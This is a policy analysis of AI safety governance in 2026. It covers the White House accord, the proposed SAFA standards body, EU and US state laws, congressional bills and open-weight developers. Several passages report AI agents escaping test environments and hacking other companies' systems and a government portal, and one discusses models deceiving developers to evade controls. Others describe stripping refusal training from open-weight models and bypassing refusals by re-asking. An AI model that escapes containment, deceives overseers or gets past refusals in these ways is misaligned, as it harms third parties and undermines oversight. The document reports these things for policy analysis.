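| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

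Setting dates is an improvement, because a company can now miss a deadline. But the auditors are due a month before the standards, so at first they will have little to audit against. The companies promised only to "aim" to hold the board meeting. The controls are supposed to monitor certain critical areas that nobody has fully defined, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese account of the American outlet Semafor's report on the companies' meeting with the White House working group. A company could therefore meet every deadline with narrow controls and easy standards. Outsiders will find the timetable for technical controls the easiest item to judge, because the companies have to announce it.

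In October, the government's task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord, however, gives the task force no means of punishing such a failure.

There may be an indirect penalty, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers and has treated broken public promises as deception. Facebook settled a case of this kind over privacy in 2012, broke the settlement, and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor would take a similar risk. A company with weak controls would be much safer, because the FTC would have to show that they weren't "robust". Trump doesn't seem to have had this route in mind. Duball noticed that Trump left out the FTC when he listed agencies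 that could deal with misuse of AI.

### SAFA

The plan for SAFA predates the accord. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. In July, Demis Hassabis had proposed a federally supervised equivalent of FINRA for AI.

The three companies wanted federal oversight at first. The White House considered a regulator run jointly by government and industry and drafted an executive order to create it, but the order stalled. Stan reports that it lacked support inside the administration. A Chinese-language report by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the delay to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. Both explanations could be true, since the administration listens to both men and their objections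 could have weakened its support. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

So SAFA has kept FINRA as its model but lost the SEC. Its founders hope to launch it by early 2027. As 李 describes the plan, it would:

- support testing by third parties before a developer releases a model
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
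- spell out what companies must do to keep the voluntary commitments they have already made
- certify independent auditors.

The item on existing commitments could be the most valuable, though it sounds modest. Wang and colleagues had to write their own test for the 2023 White House commitments. If SAFA wrote such a test, any outsider could apply it, even if SAFA never punished anyone.

Nobody has said what SAFA could do to a member that breaks its rules. The working group also disagrees about whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, already does some testing, but some of the group think it lacks the resources. They would have SAFA run its own tests as well, but they haven't settled how it would divide the work with CAISI.

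Membership is undecided too. The founders don't expect SAFA to assess Meta or most developers of open models in its first round, though it could cover them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would write the benchmarks for judging that, so developers of open models worry that their competitors will decide who is covered. This is a milder form of the complaint that the leading laboratories are a cartel.

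The founders were also discussing who should run SAFA. Candidates for the top posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser; and Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI. For scientific adviser, they considered Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The founders had not approached everyone on the list. Barnes or Christiano would bring expertise but also a conflict of interest to manage, because SAFA might have to certify METR as an auditor or rule on whether OpenAI had broken a commitment.

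### Measuring them against the older bodies

| Condition | White House accord | SAFA as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Competent outsiders inspect | Yes, but each company hires its own | It would certify auditors and might test models |
| A poor result is costly | No stated penalty | Undecided |
| Companies can't easily stay out | They can | They apparently can |
| Members suffer from each other's failures | Partly | Partly |
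| A regulator can step in | Not under the accord | Not in the plan |

The accord looks most like Responsible Care after the association introduced outside certification. That version is better than the one the pollution studies examined, but there is little evidence that it is good enough. The accord is also less complete as an industry agreement, because Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, didn't sign, and neither did any foreign developer.

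SAFA could end up closer to INPO, which has no formal power to fine anyone either. INPO's strength came from close inspection, ratings that other chief executives heard, and attention from an insurer and a regulator. SAFA could copy the first two without anyone's permission. For example, it could send engineers from Google and Anthropic to watch how OpenAI tests a model for two weeks, then read out a rating to all the members. AI companies would object that visitors might learn trade secrets. Nuclear operators had less to fear, because utilities in different regions mostly didn't compete for the same customers. SAFA might therefore need to use former employees and outside specialists as inspectors, though their knowledge would be somewhat less up to date.

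AI developers can be harmed by each other's failures. When an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, people demanded tighter rules for the whole industry, and a catastrophe would probably lead to restrictions on everyone. But smaller failures can help a rival, because a business that no longer trusts OpenAI's agents may switch to Claude. Members will therefore probably cooperate more readily on preventing disasters than on admitting near misses, even though they would learn the most from near misses.

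The small number of companies is an advantage, because in the free-riding example a company in an industry of three got back enough of the benefit to make spending on safety worthwhile. But that example leaves out the race to release models. If spending on safety also delays a model by three months, the lost sales could easily exceed $20 million. SAFA without penalties should therefore work best for cheap measures, such as common incident reports, and worst for anything that delays a launch.

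Governments and large customers could supply some of the enforcement power SAFA lacks. California's law and the EU's AI Act already bind several of the same companies, though neither makes SAFA's rules compulsory. Large customers could refuse to buy models from a company with a poor rating, but SAFA would have to publish its ratings, which INPO does not do.

### Is a weak body better than none?

Supporters of self-regulation first argue that an industry body would have more expertise than a government regulator. Much of what a rule-writer needs to know about frontier models is secret or exists only in the heads of the people who train them. Government pay scales make it hard to hire those people, whereas an industry body could pay market wages.

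Self-regulation can also be faster than legislation. Duball quotes Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, saying that advances in AI had "rendered obsolete" the principles and proposed laws in an earlier House report on the technology. A standards body could change a virology test within weeks once every model started passing it.

Law can also build on private standards later. American steam boilers used to explode regularly. In 1905 one blew up at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state passed boiler rules two years later, but they applied only there. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers then wrote a common code, with technical detail that legislators couldn't have supplied, and published it in 1915. States and cities gradually made it compulsory.

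Zuckerberg and Amodei both describe the accord as a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied and presented it as the companies accepting responsibility, according to Basu. Londono calls it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered.

Critics mainly object that the companies will write their own rules and then hire the people who check them. The Gujarat experiment and Enron both give good reason to worry about that. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who runs a centre on internet and society at Harvard, told the American broadcaster NPR that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, according to Stan.

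李 reports that someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said creating such organisations may not solve the problem, and that companies and politicians sometimes set up a new body to answer public concern. The speaker's experience with the Forum makes these doubts harder to dismiss as hostility to the industry. SAFA's founders would need to explain what it will do that the Forum could not have done with more money and a stronger mandate.

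A weak body might also make a strong law less likely. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), using experiments in which voters, environmental activists and government officials considered companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. Wide membership would therefore make SAFA more useful, but also better at delaying a law.

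The experiments measured what people wanted from hypothetical policies, not what legislatures did. The boiler code shows that a private standard can help bring about a law. Which of these outcomes occurs probably depends on public demand, and Thomas cites a finding that 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. SAFA seems worth having if it publishes its standards and lets outsiders see who has met them. If it kept both private, the companies would still get most of the political benefit, but the public would be very little safer.

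### Putting a government behind it

Thomas would keep the industry body but add the supervisor that SAFA lacks. The design closely follows FINRA's:

1. Congress creates a new agency and requires every AI company above certain levels of computing, revenue and research spending to join a self-regulatory organisation.
2. The agency recognises the Frontier Model Forum as that organisation. Its members' fees pay for it.
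3. Each member has a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approves.
4. The organisation proposes rules. The agency has to decide on major ones within months, after public comment, while minor ones take effect at once unless the agency suspends them.
5. The organisation can suspend a model, fine its developer or, in extreme cases, shut the developer out of the business. If it fails to act, the agency can sue.

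If a new model scored above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, the developer would have to run further safety tests and submit the results. If the results were poor, the developer would have to add safeguards or not release the model. If the developer released the model anyway, the organisation could suspend it and impose a fine with the force of federal law.

Making membership compulsory deals with the race. In the two-company game, a company scored 0 if it was careful and its rival wasn't. A rule that binds both companies removes that outcome, as long as someone detects breaches. A legal mandate would also protect members from competition law when they wrote and followed the rules, a protection SAFA can't offer.

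Thomas argues that several rival proposals would have much the same result. Under "regulatory markets", the government would set up an expert group to license private auditors, and developers would need an auditor's approval before releasing a model. Under "private governance", developers that joined a certified private body would gain protection from lawsuits, but they would all lose it if the body lost its certificate because of one member's failure. A California bill, SB 813, would give some protection to developers verified by licensed outside organisations. Thomas thinks the bill would not stop the race because companies could choose not to take part. It also gives developers no direct role in writing the standards, which others may see as its main attraction.

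Industry influence is the obvious weakness of Thomas's own plan. FINRA's board must have a majority of directors from outside the industry. If an AI body had perhaps a dozen members and gave each a seat, it would need at least 13 independent directors to meet the same standard. Thomas thinks a small membership would make supervision easier, since a fraudster like Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers but not among a dozen AI companies. Fraud would be harder to hide, but the companies would also be much more powerful than most brokers. FINRA can expel a small broker without disturbing the market, whereas expelling OpenAI would cut off more than a billion weekly users, so the threat might not be believable. In that case, the body would have to rely mainly on temporarily suspending a single model.

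Thomas also plays down the risk that large companies will use the rules against small ones, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars and safety tests add little to that. This argument is reasonable for a company trying to overtake Google but less convincing for one that fine-tunes someone else's open model at a small fraction of the cost, so the risk would depend heavily on where Congress set the thresholds.

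The courts could slow enforcement. Under the US constitution, a private body may use government power only if a public agency makes the final decision. In November 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. A year-long review is tolerable in a dispute with a broker but would be far too slow for a model that was already helping people attack power grids. The new agency would therefore have to be able to confirm a suspension within hours.

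In April 2026, Thomas called a supervised body the most politically viable path to regulation. There is some reason to doubt this, because a draft order for a joint public-private regulator failed within months, even though three leading developers wanted federal oversight. An act of Congress would be harder to achieve than an order, but also harder for the next president to revoke.

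## How binding AI laws work

The European Union and California already impose safety duties on frontier developers directly by law, rather than through an industry body, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus that developers should be required to adopt and publish safety frameworks. There is much less agreement on who should check that companies follow the frameworks and what penalties they should face if they don't.

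### Four laws compared

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU's AI Act also gives a regulator direct power over the model.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
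| Who has the heaviest duties | Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same as California | Large frontier developers |
| Main documents | Technical file for the regulator, public summary of training data | Public safety framework, report with each new model | Public safety framework | Public safety framework |
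| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Who checks | The European Commission, which can test the model | The attorney general, who can sue | An office in the state's financial regulator | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 |

The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's and has no revenue test. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is therefore subject to the heavier EU duties but not to any under California's frontier law. Once a developer knows that a model will cross the EU threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. It can then argue that the model is less dangerous than the amount of computing used to train it suggests. The Commission can also apply the heavier duties to a model below the threshold if it considers the model dangerous enough.

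California imposes lighter duties on a developer that passes the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million a year. It must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework.

The EU gave developers more time to make older models comply. A developer that put a model on the European market before August 2025 has until August 2027.

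### What companies must publish and report

California law requires a large AI developer to follow its published safety framework, but the developer can change that framework at any time, even to weaken its commitments, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic could therefore lawfully replace its pledge to pause.

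California's law also covers models that a company has not released to the public. About every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. This is useful because a company may use its most capable model for months before releasing it. The EU's duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the market.

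The deadlines for reporting incidents get more attention than the definition of an incident, which matters at least as much. California's law has four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
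- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

If a model escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, the developer could reasonably argue that no report was required unless the model had also deceived it. New York's shorter deadline would make no difference if the event didn't have to be reported. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a federal proposal. The proposal would close part of this gap because its definition doesn't require actual harm, but it leaves out deception by the model.

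The EU's Act also defines serious incidents by the harm they cause, though its list includes serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which developers have five days to report. A breach that injures no one is therefore more likely to require a report under the EU rules than under California law.

### Who checks

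The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't show whether the company complies, or if independent scientists warn of a serious risk, the office can test the model or appoint experts to do so. It can ask for access through the model's ordinary interface or for the source code. If it finds a problem, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

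California has no inspector of this kind. The Office of Emergency Services collects reports, and the attorney general can go to court. The state relies heavily on employees to reveal what the reports omit, so the law protects those who disclose a serious danger and requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for warnings. New York will have an office that specialises in frontier developers and could develop more expertise than a general prosecutor has.

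Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits address the main weakness of the other two state laws, which mostly rely on companies to report on themselves. The audit requirement takes effect a year after the rest of the law, which gives the very small auditing profession some time to grow.

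### What a breach costs

The maximum fines are very different:

- EU: 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher
- California: $1 million per violation
- New York: $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

For a developer with €30 billion in annual turnover, the maximum EU penalty is 0.03 × €30 billion = €900 million, or about 11 days of turnover. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or less than 20 minutes of turnover if a dollar is worth about a euro.

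Suppose the developer can earn an extra €300 million in profit by skipping some tests and releasing a model early. The EU maximum would deter this only if the chance of detection were at least 300/900, or one in three. Under New York's maximum, the developer would still gain about €299 million even if the state were certain to catch it. If a court found ten separate violations, the fines would total only $28 million.

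So the EU fine, unlike New York's, could outweigh the gain from an early release. But the Commission must keep fines proportionate, and European regulators seldom impose the maximum. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion under the EU's data protection law, the largest such fine at the time. That was about 1% of Meta's turnover, and the law allows up to 4%. If the Commission also imposed about a quarter of the maximum, our developer would pay €225 million, less than it gained.

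The power to restrict a model may therefore be a stronger deterrent than the fine. If a quarter of the developer's turnover came from the EU, it would lose about €144 million in sales for each week it could not sell there. After a little over six weeks, the lost sales would equal the maximum fine.

New York's fine also punishes different conduct, mainly failures to publish a framework, follow it and make required reports. The legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed it. A company that skips a test may therefore have broken no state law if its framework never promised that test. Filing the paperwork costs far less than $1 million, so the fines are large enough to make a company do it, but they probably can't do more on their own.

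### US government testing before release

Federal practice changed quickly in 2026, although Congress passed no law on frontier models. In April, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos with exceptional hacking abilities. The government responded as follows:

- 2 June: President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified test of hacking ability within 60 days, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The result decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models can give the government access for up to 30 days before release, as Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier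 Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains.
- 12 June: The Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.
- 26 June: Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of trusted partners. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group only.
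- 30 June: The department lifted the controls on Anthropic.
- Early August: The administration finished the voluntary framework for testing but didn't publish it. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The account of the Anthropic order comes from a letter by five Democratic senators, published by the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026). They write that the government first cited an undisclosed security concern, which later turned out to be a narrow jailbreak.

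The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the government created one anyway. The Center is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes Trump, but its evidence on GPT-5.6 comes largely from OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch and was limiting it "at the request of the US government". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

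"Approval" is a fair description of what happened with GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted to release the model, the government asked it to hold back, and the full launch followed only after the government agreed. OpenAI had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. An 18-day stop to all sales would cost the developer in our example about €1.5 billion in turnover, so it would have a strong reason to comply with a legally voluntary request.

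The evidence for a general licensing system is weaker. It rests mainly on two episodes within a month, and export controls are a poor tool for blocking a release because they restrict access by foreigners. A developer that could verify nationality might have obeyed the June order and continued to serve Americans. The government can put heavy pressure on a developer before release, but nobody has shown that it has a clear legal power to refuse permission.

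A formal licence would at least come with a published test, a deadline and a right of appeal. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center's article, later pointed out in the legal publication Lawfare that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or who had seen it (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The Center worries that a president could secretly favour one company or political party. But it accepts that the June action may have been legitimate, and that a president may need power to restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure and court review.

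The senators are more concerned about competition with China. They argue that customers will turn to Chinese models if American ones can become unavailable without notice, and note that shares in one Chinese laboratory roughly doubled after the June order. The share price may have risen for other reasons, but a hospital or a bank has good reason not to depend on a product it could suddenly lose.

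Government review could reduce outside testing. In September the White House asked for American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK's AI Security Institute tested them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The UK institute publishes more of its results than the American reviewers do, so the public may learn less about a model if the American review takes up most of the time before launch.

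The independence of the American testers is also in doubt. Their centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This may make it harder for them to report that a politically favoured company's model is dangerous.

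### Three bills in Congress

Earlier federal proposals were partly meant to replace state law. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June 2026, contained wording that could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Seven weeks later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the draft's section on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called that pace fast for Congress on any subject. The bill is still pending in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

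Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two other bills appeared in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
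| Licence needed for release | No, but models must meet federal safety standards | Yes | No, and no binding federal safety standards |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Government can block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the MONITOR Act's licence system, a model stays off the market until the regulator approves it, so a slow or understaffed regulator delays everyone. The other two bills let a model go on sale unless the government blocks it, so a slow regulator lets dangerous models through. A licence is safer if mistakes could be catastrophic, but it gives officials more opportunity to favour particular companies. Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.

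The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier in a model's life, because government evaluators would test the model before the company used it internally as well as before release. The evaluators wouldn't depend on the company for fees. That dependence was the main problem for the pollution auditors in Gujarat. But they would depend on the government, and the doubts about CAISSI show how that could go wrong. CAISSI would also need many more staff to put competent people inside every leading developer.

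Independent organisations have the opposite weakness, an incentive to please their clients. The July version of the FRONTIER Act dealt with this partly by having a federal official license and oversee them, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). If the official could withdraw a lenient tester's licence, testers would have more to lose by being lenient. That version also allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting three months could cost about $90 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. The developer in our example would still gain more than it was fined, but by much less.

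The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with the speed of AI development. The regulator could make companies set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limit what they put into developing a model. It could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Because the government would impose such a limit, it would avoid the competition-law problem that a private agreement to slow down would face. But it would need a measure of capability that companies can't easily game, and there isn't one yet.

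The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a model broke into another company's servers during a test, the victim could claim its losses from the developer even if nobody had told the model to attack. This would give developers a reason to contain their models whether or not a regulator was watching. Liability would work less well for a disaster whose damages exceeded the developer's worth.

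The Act's biggest weakness is the delay before most of it takes effect. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to stop a model, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months later. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. OpenAI went from the broad release of GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra in about five months. A regulator needs time to hire people and write standards, but it could begin with simpler duties, such as incident reports, which state law already requires from several developers.

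*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs saying that "no industry gets to police itself", and Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, welcoming an outside check on the companies' work. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it hasn't passed will lapse then, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help the bills get hearings, but the president could still veto them.

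### Australia's plan

Australia announced on 10 November 2026 that it would also legislate, after an OpenAI agent got into a government Medicare portal without permission. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, lists six duties for developers of the most sophisticated models:

1. Keep security controls in place during development and use.
2. Identify and manage serious risks.
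3. Submit models to independent evaluation.
4. Notify the government quickly of significant incidents.
5. Publish safety and security frameworks.
6. Update their practices as standards change.

The listed duties resemble those in California's law, with compulsory outside evaluation added. A new regulator would enforce them, and the government expects to introduce the legislation in early 2027. It has also suggested creating a criminal offence for AI companies that fail to prevent harm.

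None of this is binding yet. When the government made the announcement, it had not published a bill or decided which companies the law would cover or how large the penalties would be. Australia is also a small market for a frontier developer, so a threat to restrict sales there would carry less weight than one from the EU. Australia's rules will probably have more effect if they match those elsewhere closely enough that a developer can satisfy several governments with one evaluation.

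### Enforcement so far

There is little evidence yet of how these laws work in practice, partly because they are new. New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force, and the European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The cases would concern AI agents that got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly been asking both companies since at least mid-October how they test and contain their models.

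These cases could depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption covers the incidents. But the Act's preamble says developers of the most capable models should manage a model's risks throughout its life, and the exemption looks much weaker if the model in the test was already on sale. If the lawyers are right, the EU can't punish a developer for an accident that happens while it is building a model. That would be a serious gap, since some of the most dangerous moments may come before release.

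In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

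The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a framework the company wrote for itself. The attorney general would have to persuade a court that an unclear sentence had only one reasonable meaning, and the fine would be at most $1 million per violation. The Midas Project can't bring the case itself, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty.

The most forceful government action against a frontier developer in 2026, the June order to Anthropic, didn't use any of these laws. It took two models off the market within hours, whereas the Commission may need months to finish an investigation. But Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no public explanation of what it had to fix. A good law would combine that speed with the EU's published rules and right to go to court, which the emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act are meant to do.

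## Developers outside the agreements

When the US government made Anthropic switch off two models in June 2026, customers could still turn to other developers, including several that have signed none of the main agreements on AI safety. How much it matters that one developer hasn't signed depends on the danger. Most accidents like the Hugging Face hack won't happen if nine developers out of ten test their agents in properly sealed environments. But if one developer publishes a model that can help make a virus, anyone can get that help, even if the other nine withhold similar models.

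### Who has signed what

The table covers 14 large developers. The Seoul column uses the UK government's list from February 2025, when MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined. The EU column uses the first list of signatories, from August 2025.

| Country | Developer | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
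| US | Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US | Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US | OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US | Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| US | Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| US | Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| US | xAI (SpaceX) | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes |
| US | Nvidia | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Z.ai | No | Yes | No | No |
| China | MiniMax | No | Yes | No | No |
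| China | Alibaba | No | No | No | No |
| China | DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |
| China | Moonshot AI | No | No | No | No |
| France | Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in all four columns, and the same three companies are planning SAFA. The Seoul commitments have the most signatories but have been the easiest to ignore, since Z.ai, MiniMax and Mistral all signed but did not publish the safety frameworks they had promised.

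The Forum has few members partly because of its entry rules. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety, support outside evaluations, and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. A start-up might meet the first two conditions but be unable to afford the third.

Developers outside the agreements also affect what the members are willing to do. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all expressed support for being able to slow or pause development, but no company offered to go first. The Future of Life Institute points out that they attached the same kind of condition: well-funded companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time and on terms that others could verify.

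### Why safeguards don't last once the weights are public

Most of the leading Chinese developers, and Mistral, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The standard definition of open-source AI also requires the full recipe for the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included it. Not all open-weight developers are outsiders, since Amazon belongs to the Forum and publishes the weights of its Ergo model.

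With a closed model, every question passes through the developer's computers. The developer can filter questions and answers, notice a customer who keeps asking about nerve agents, ban that customer, fix a newly discovered jailbreak and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this when someone downloads a model's weights and runs it on their own machines.

The model's training to refuse harmful requests remains, but users can remove that too. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid most of the refusals in Meta's Llama 2 with one graphics processor and less than $200. Sometimes users don't need to remove the training at all. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks in the institute's tests, and the testers got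 past this by asking again.

A more durable safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from a small model's training data. The model still lacked this knowledge after they trained it on 300 million tokens of such material, though it could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. This method is promising for biology, where much of the danger lies in specialised facts. It would probably work less well for hacking, because a model that is very good at writing software will tend to be good at breaking it.

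### How far behind open-weight models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the score of the best open-weight model on an index of general ability and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

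The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gives an estimate made for the research group Epoch AI in October, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model. In July, AISI had estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, after both estimates. On 8 December AISI reported, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the model performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. In June the US government had barred all foreigners from using Mythos 5. Five months later, anyone in the world could download a model roughly as good at hacking, at least on those tests.

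These figures depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train models on public questions, sometimes by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The leading companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, as Raschka notes, so the most capable model may be further ahead of the open ones than these comparisons show.

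### How long a limit protects anyone

Suppose the leading companies all agree to stop at their current level on 1 January, and everyone else keeps up the present pace. If open-weight models trail by the estimated three months overall and six to seven months in hacking, one would match the leading companies' models in general ability around the start of April and in hacking during July. After that, the limit would no longer prevent anyone from getting that level of ability. If the limit lasted a full year, the outsiders would end the year about nine months ahead in general ability.

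Developers outside the agreements would probably catch up more slowly than this, because some of them train their models on answers from the leading ones and would have nothing better to copy during a pause. But it seems unwise to count on a lag of much more than a year. A 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei proposes for legislation, would end before these developers caught up. The "extra year or two" in his September essay would need some of them to take part.

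A short limit can still be useful if people use the time to fix weaknesses. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. Defenders would have to be quick, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

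Attackers also get more attempts for their money. At the developers' list prices, a long hacking run in AISI's tests cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was the weakest of the three, but someone with $85 could run it about 70 times.

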